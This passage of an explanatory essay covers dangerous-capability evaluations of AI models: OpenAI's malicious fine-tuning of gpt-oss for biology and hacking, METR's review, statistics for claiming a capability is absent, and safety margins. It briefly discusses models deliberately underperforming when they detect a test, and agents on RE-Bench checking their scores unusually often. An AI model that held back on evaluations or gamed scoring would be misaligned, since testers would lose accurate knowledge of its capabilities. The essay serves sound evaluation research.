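|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 20 |
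| Fixing errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 63 |

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused them. Most of the later increase came from removing the refusals, and the browsing and biology training added only 9 points. On ProtocolQA, the fully trained version scored 1.7 points higher than the released one. Wallace and colleagues say the uncertainty on some tests is several points, so this difference could be due to chance.

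The sources differ slightly on the last row. Wallace and colleagues write that the trained model beat o3 by one point, while in the model card o3 scored higher. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the final one, so their numbers don't match exactly. In both sources, the two models were nearly level on practical knowledge, and o3 was well ahead at fixing protocols.

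SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, which suggested that it might advance the open-weight frontier a little. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them and concluded that its release wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, a conclusion OpenAI might not have reached a few weeks earlier.

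### The hacking results

OpenAI reported that the hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. It estimated the score as pass@12, from 16 attempts at each challenge. The extra training seemed to help slightly, but the difference from the original model was within the margin of error.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, and no model completed any of them unaided. (Wallace and colleagues suggest that hints led to some successes, but the model card says they didn't.) Because every model failed, these results can't show which model is better. They do suggest that all the models were less capable on these tasks than a cybersecurity professional, whom Wallace and colleagues expected to be able to complete all five.

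Removing refusals couldn't improve the hacking scores because gpt-oss had never refused these tests. Browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, and giving up early and guessing. Giving up early might count as a spurious failure under METR's guide. The researchers tried several other methods, including copying another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose between possible next steps, but none added more than 4 points.

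They also estimated what more attempts would achieve. They fitted a curve of the form

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where setting α to 1 gives the earlier formula for independent attempts. If α is less than 1, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so each extra one helps less. With an α of 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones.

Wallace and colleagues estimated from this curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. They thought a well-resourced group might make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. The finding that gpt-oss scored below o3 therefore applies to about a dozen attempts per challenge, and some attackers could make many more.

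OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High in either field.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. METR published an account of its part in October 2025. OpenAI had shown it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, after malicious fine-tuning. The preliminary results in the draft were also for o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after METR commented.

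For the review, OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that its conclusions didn't change during this process but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

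METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a decision about whether a model was High might depend on it. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and trained gpt-oss on material more similar to the test. OpenAI also described the adversary more clearly, reported refusals separately from other failures, and plotted the effect of extra computation.

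METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. METR's overall table adds up to 8 of 17 recommendations implemented, while OpenAI counted 9, perhaps because it included the one that METR considered only partly done. OpenAI acted on five of the seven recommendations about elicitation but only two of the six about additional tests.

The three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined an urgent request to use a stronger scaffold across all its tests, saying it had tried this on some of them and expected little further gain. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds. The reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory troubleshooting poorly, but OpenAI thought removing it would leave a large gap.

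METR's main remaining doubt was about the threshold for High, because OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for it, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA and experts scored 54%, but they can't tell whether a score of 40% would have changed the decision.

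### What the test left open

OpenAI did much of what the earlier sections recommend. It named an adversary, trained the model as that adversary might and described the comparison. The result is good evidence that a capable team using OpenAI's methods couldn't quickly make gpt-oss much better at hacking, but weaker evidence about what everyone else could do over several years.

The original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of AI chip, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The adversary's assumed seven-figure budget could therefore be as large as the cost of that run, so the assumption that the adversary can't build a similar model must rest largely on a lack of expertise. A government could spend far more. METR mentions another case outside the threat model, in which a biology start-up retrains the model extensively for its own purposes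 and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

Better data might matter more than a bigger budget. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. Their hacking challenges, for example, covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. In October 2025, *EdgeRunner 20B* described a version of the smaller gpt-oss model trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It matched or exceeded GPT-5 on military tests that its developers had written, including one on cyber operations. This suggests that a large, carefully chosen dataset can make up for a model's smaller size in a narrow field. But the tests may have suited the training data, so they don't show that gpt-oss could match GPT-5 at real attacks.

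The choice of training method can also change the result. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models to hack, compares two models that other developers had made by further training the same starting model in different ways. The starting model scored 19.7% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while the two resulting models scored 23.4% and 4.8%. A small gain from one method, such as OpenAI's on hacking, therefore doesn't show how much another method could achieve.

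Wallace and colleagues also used simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones had improved other models' results. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, researchers improved an agent's performance on a hacking benchmark by more than 40% relative to its starting level, with no outside help and only eight hours of H100 time, which would cost $16 at the same assumed price. OpenAI's failed attempts to get more from gpt-oss are some evidence that it had less room to improve, but they don't rule out gains from scaffolds that nobody had yet built.

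### How later models changed the comparison

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, "below o3" meant below one of the company's most capable models, but that soon changed. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By then, as the headline suggests, OpenAI expected its next models to reach High. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, also entered GPT-5 in elite hacking contests. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. In September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the level above High.

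None of this makes the gpt-oss result wrong, because o3 was still below High in August 2025 and its scores haven't changed. But o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the best model attackers can get. The newer models could also make gpt-oss more dangerous by helping someone write better training data or build a better scaffold for it. Even so, an attacker with a stronger open-weight model would often do better to use that model directly, and gpt-oss would then add little to the danger.

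The comparison with other open-weight models has the opposite weakness. It keeps up with the field, but it gets easier to pass as the field becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model counts as High at 60 points on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring 4 points more than the last. Each developer can fairly say that its release made little difference, but the fifth model reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed baseline, like the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold, would also show the total increase.

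In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described open-weight models as level with the best closed ones. A developer could then pass OpenAI's comparison by matching the strongest open-weight model, even if both models were above the High threshold. The article also reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks didn't yet cover open-source models, so their developers were free to choose the easier comparison.

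## Stating the result and claiming that a capability is absent

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached the High threshold. It is harder to support a claim that a capability is absent than a claim that it is present. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do the task under the tested conditions, but after a failure, another prompt, tool or attempt might still work.

Barnett and Thiergart describe a success as conclusive evidence of a capability and treat it as a lower bound on what the model can do. They point out that a score predicts performance on other tasks drawn from the same set, but a model may do much better on real targets, which don't come from a test set. A company therefore knows that its safeguards have to handle capabilities above the lower bound, but it doesn't know how far above.

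### The limit after a run of failures

Failures still carry some information. Suppose a model fails n independent attempts at a task, each with the same chance of success, p. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains that the 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a run happen only 5% of the time:

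(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 100 failures the limit is about 3% (2.95%). For large n, 3/n is a good approximation.

Even a 3% chance per attempt can matter, because an attacker may be able to try more than once. If the true chance is at this limit, 200 independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.05² = 0.25%, so an attacker who can make that many, and can tell when one has worked, has a 99.75% chance of succeeding. The model's true chance may well be zero, but 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish zero from 3%.

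More generally, after n failures the upper limit for an attacker with k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failures in a row | Upper limit for one attempt | Upper limit for 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 99.75% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 68% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 25% |
| 5,700 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.6% |

If a tester makes only as many attempts as the attacker can make, and all of them fail, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is still 95%, which offers little reassurance. Lowering that limit to 10% for an attacker who can make 200 attempts takes about 5,700 failed attempts with no successes. At $168 each, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost about $960,000.

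These figures are for repeated attempts at one task. If the model tries 100 different tasks once each and fails them all, the 3% limit applies to its average chance of success across tasks of that kind. The model might be certain to succeed on 2% of them and have no chance on the rest. An attacker would then probably gain nothing from 200 attempts on one particular network, but would soon find a vulnerable one by trying many different networks.

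Attempts are also rarely independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard correction for attempts that come in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, those 2,000 failures provide about as much evidence as 1,050 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.5, about as much as 360. Kaur regards this as a rough guide and recommends that published limits use a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run a single trial. Counting the prompts as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

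### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns the same reasoning into a formal test. The tester chooses a safety threshold, p₀, and checks whether the results are strong enough evidence that the model's true success rate is below it. "Absent" then means that the success rate is below p₀, and the tester has to state the value of p₀.

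With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the tester needs 299 failures in a row, or 473 attempts in total if one succeeds. A test can be too small to reliably clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail all 299 attempts only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of correctly clearing a model the test's power, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive curves showing how it changes with the number of trials.

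In a sequential version of the test, the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing for many capabilities at once requires stronger evidence for each one. If a company tests for ten capabilities with a 5% risk of error each, and the model is exactly at the threshold for all ten, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is about 40% (assuming the tests are independent). A simple correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which limits the risk to 0.5% per test.

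Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones with negative results had too little statistical power at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Kaur shows that the same number of failed attempts is weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. That result makes a true rate of 1% about 14 times less likely relative to 0.5%, but it makes a rate of 0.1% only 1.3 times less likely relative to 0.05%. A model that produced harmful output 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Kaur writes about harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to successful break-ins.

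All of these limits apply only to the conditions of the test. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long questions about biological threats only because it refused them. A million refusals would have given an upper limit of 0.0003% for that version, but no information about the version with its refusals removed. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on another unless there is a reason to think the two are related. More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't make up for a prompt, a tool or a round of training that nobody tried.

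### Could the testers have found it?

A failed search is better evidence of absence if the searchers usually find what they are looking for. Let q₁ be the chance that a team gets a success from a model that has the capability, and q₀ the chance that it reports one from a model that lacks it. When the team finds nothing,

odds that the model has the capability = earlier odds × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

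Kaur gives the example of a team with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1. If the model initially had a 50% chance of having the capability, one failed campaign by this team lowers that chance to 10%. With a q₀ of 0.85, it falls only to 40%. A q₀ that high could come from a grading program that accepts cheating, or from experts who do the hard steps themselves.

To estimate q₁, the team needs a reference model known to have the capability, which Kaur calls a positive control. A password-locked model can serve as one. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if planted abilities are easier to find than natural ones, or if the new model performs below its ability when it detects the test. Repeating the campaign helps only if the new team would notice what the old one missed.

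### Two readings of a score

Joshua Clymer's analysis for Redwood Research treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper bound on some measure of harm. By contrast, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), a paper on governing offensive AI, calls a developer's evaluation "a *lower bound*, not an upper bound", because it measures only what the developer elicited with its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget. Someone with a better scaffold or more computation could elicit more. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a mathematical model of how well testing can track AI progress, also treats test results as estimates of a lower bound.

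Each reading depends on assumptions about the test.

| | For the score to be a lower bound | For the score to be an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | The actor could get everything the testers used | The testers did at least as well as the actor could |
| Tasks | At least as hard as the real attack | No harder than the real attack |
| Scoring | No false successes | No false failures |
| The model | Its own work produced the successes | It did not hold back, or training removed the habit |
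| Chance | The claim uses the lower end of the uncertainty range | The claim uses the upper end |
| Time | The actor can still get the same model and tools | Nobody has found better methods since |

The 47% score is a lower bound for the funded group, as long as its targets are no harder than the simulated networks, because the group can do everything the testers did. The novice may not get past the model's refusals, so the score isn't a lower bound for them.

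An upper bound requires much more, and the assumption about the model holding back is especially hard to check. Clymer imagines a developer randomly splitting ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model deliberately underperforms on only one task, such as colluding with another model, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects it. In early 2025 Clymer didn't think models were capable enough to hold back selectively, but a developer would need new evidence of this for each new model. To support his point about models imitating humans, Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did.

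The two views are compatible. An elicitation score alone is at most a lower bound on risk, but Riegler and colleagues agree, citing Clymer, that elicitation can give an upper bound under strong assumptions. A lower bound above the danger threshold is enough reason for a company to add safeguards, but a company that wants to leave them out needs an upper bound below the threshold.

Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also supports restricting access to models, though they think restriction alone is not enough. If a developer can't tell how much capability others will elicit from a model, keeping it from them is a reasonable precaution. They want developers to publish each result as a lower bound along with its elicitation conditions, and they want independent testers to have the resources to try what the developer couldn't.

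### Measuring a curve in place of a best score

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that neither an average score nor a best score measures a capability. They compare a benchmark score to taking the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some glass tubes of unknown liquid, and recording whether each one reacts. Five do, so the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number depends on which indicators happened to be available, and it doesn't predict what the tea would do to anything else.

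They propose measuring how the chance of success changes as the task gets more demanding. They write this as

p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, π stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and θ stands for the relevant properties of the system. The tester keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v happens. For a capability, the important features are the demands of the task. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or the model seems to be under supervision.

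Their example is arithmetic. A tester might expect success to depend on the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The tester can measure all three before giving the model any problems, and then vary each separately. The model's success rate might fall slowly as the numbers get longer but collapse beyond a certain number of steps. A tester who needs a single figure could report the largest number of steps at which the model still succeeds reliably.

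A common equation for such a curve, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* takes from the theory of educational testing, is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the demand of the task on the same scale, and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. The chance is 50% when the demand equals the ability. (Propensities need a hill-shaped curve, because a model can fail by being too cautious or too reckless.)

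For dangerous capabilities, the most useful feature of this approach is that a tester may be able to learn about a task without running it. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the demands of harmless tasks with the same structure as the dangerous one, then extending the curve to the dangerous one. They compare this to engineers estimating how much load a material can take without testing it until it fails catastrophically. For hacking, the shared features might include how many steps must be chained together, how unfamiliar the flaw is and how much specialist knowledge the attack needs.

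The further a tester extends the curve, the more its exact shape matters. In this invented example, two models each have an ability of 12 steps, and the tester has harmless tasks of up to 16 steps.

| Steps required | Model with a = 0.5 | Model with a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 92% |
| 8 | 88% | 77% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 23% |
| 32 (predicted) | 0.005% | 0.25% |

The models look fairly similar on the tasks that the tester can run, but their predicted success rates per attempt differ by a factor of more than 50 on a 32-step attack, which is as long as The Last Ones. With 500 attempts, one model would have about a 2% chance of succeeding and the other about 71%. Both predictions also assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond 16 steps, which the tester can't check with harmless tasks of up to 16 steps.

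Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, have put much of this into practice. They wrote 18 scales for the demands of a task, each with criteria for levels from 0 to 5 and above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, various kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. The researchers had a language model use these criteria to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and then estimated the abilities of 15 models from their success at each level. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure because the model's second ability is lower than the task demands.

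Predictions based on these ratings were better than those of several other methods, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that demand scales can help predict success on unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence that they can help predict success on dangerous tasks from results on harmless ones, because Zhou and colleagues used common AI benchmarks.

Response curves avoid several problems that a single score has. They show what makes a model fail, and they don't depend on how many easy tasks a benchmark happens to contain. The tester measures the demands separately from the model's results, so difficulty isn't defined simply as what models fail at. But the tester must still decide what counts as ideal conditions in at least three places.

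Voudouris and colleagues say that the tester must first define the system, which could be the bare model, the model with its filters, or the model with tools. They think no choice is right for every purpose. Prompts, tools and computation also shift the whole curve. AISI's time horizons, which come from such a curve, grew sharply when AISI raised its token limit. The tester therefore has to choose an actor and a budget before drawing the curve. Voudouris and colleagues say the main scientific challenge is finding a π that harmless and dangerous tasks share. If growing a virus depends on a kind of practical knowledge that no harmless task requires, the curve won't predict success at growing one.

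They also criticise red-teaming because it samples a tiny region of situations that people chose for their effect. This is a fair objection to using red-teaming to measure propensity. For assessing what a threat actor could do, though, the most informative result would be the curve under the best set-up the actor could find, which would combine their approach with red-teaming's search for a best case.

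### Leaving room for later improvements

A company also has to allow for better methods that appear after the test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such improvements on a common scale. It expresses each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same gain in performance. If a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times the computation, the tool has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

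Davidson and colleagues found a gain above 5 for most of the techniques they could measure, and above 20 for some. In one method, a second model rated 100 answers to each question and submitted the best. On a mathematics benchmark, this improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training computation. It added about 0.05% to the cost of training, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and didn't have much confidence in any individual estimate. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have built several of these techniques, such as reasoning step by step, into their models. But cheap improvements still let many more people raise a model's capabilities than could afford to train one.

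Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, similarly recommends a large margin when a developer argues that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. A large margin is easy to show for a weak model like GPT-2, but according to the guide, the argument will likely stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities, which would leave no margin.

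A company can set the size of its margin by adding up the possible errors. Suppose the invented company considers a score of 60% dangerous and repeats its tests every six months. If better methods have been adding 2 points a month to similar models' scores, the company should allow 12 points for the time between tests. It might allow 5 more for abilities its team tends to miss and 7 for sampling error. It would then act at 36% instead of 60%. Each of these numbers is uncertain, and a single new scaffold could add more than 12 points in a week. If the company publishes the weights, the margin has to cover improvements for as long as people use the model.

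Companies give little detail about their safety margins. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to lower its alert threshold or test more often if progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". Stelling and colleagues gave the framework a score of 25% for explaining how it takes later enhancements into account. They wanted to know which enhancements the company had considered and what forecasts it had made to check that the buffer was wide enough.

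### What published results leave out

Readers need to know the original test conditions to judge a margin or repeat a test with better methods. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026, looked for these conditions in academic papers on language models in fields including medicine, law, education and programming. Of the 3,052 papers for which the auditors could make the full comparison, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to the model they tested.

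| Information | Share of relevant full-text papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether a reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

The share that reported everything rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from 2026. The audit also estimates that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. A reader could easily mistake a failure by an old model without tools for a finding about what current AI can't do. However, the audit used a language model to extract this information, and it doesn't show how many conclusions would have changed under better conditions. It covers academic papers, so it doesn't measure how well AI companies report their dangerous-capability tests.

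Kaur's smaller review is closer to that question. In nine public documents from AI developers, only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none described how far the trials depended on each other. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. That number would have been more relevant because users receive individual responses.

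### A complete statement for the invented company

The invented company can now use its four scores of 4%, 22%, 47% and 93% to make a claim that other people can check. The statement below is about the funded group and includes invented details where earlier sections left them open.

| Part of the statement | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Model | The release model, with weights dated 2 November 2026 and its refusals trained away |
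| Task | Taking control of a small simulated network with no active defenders (200 networks) |
| Actor | A group with the weights, professional hackers and engineers, €1 million and six months |
| Conditions | One scaffold, a command line and standard attack tools; ten attempts per network, each checked by a program; no human help during an attempt |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt, or 10 billion in all, costing about $23,000 |
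| Training allowed | For the main result, only the removal of refusals; for a second result, training on near-copies of the test networks |
| Result | 94 of 200 networks (47%); after training on near-copies, 186 of 200 (93%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% ranges of 40–54% and 89–96%, for sampling error only; the testers recovered 80% of a hacking ability planted in an older model |
| Claim | With ten attempts at each, this group could break into at least 40% of similar undefended networks, and probably more of those it could copy and train on |
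| Not claimed | Any upper bound; any result for a novice, for the model acting by itself or for a defended network |
| Date | Testing ended on 1 December 2026 and used methods that were public by then |
| What would reopen it | Any change to the weights; a public scaffold that adds 5 points to a similar model's score; a halving of token prices; theft or publication of the weights; otherwise, a new test by 1 June 2027 |

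The company should also publish the 4% and 22% scores, so readers can see how much of the difference came from refusals and how much from tools and extra attempts. It could add a signed declaration, like METR's, that its testers know of no easy way to get a much higher score.

The model failed on 106 networks in the main test, but the company shouldn't claim that the model can't succeed on them, because ten failures on a network are compatible with a chance of success as high as 26% per attempt.

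The company promised to add safeguards to any model that can break into networks, and the 40% lower bound is enough to require them. The company might still want to tell its customers that a novice with a chat window couldn't use the model this way. That would be a claim of absence, and none of the four runs tested it. To support it, the company would have to run the separate test with real novices and decide beforehand how low their success rate must be. If 100 novices tried independently and all failed, the company could report an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate of novices using the methods available that month.
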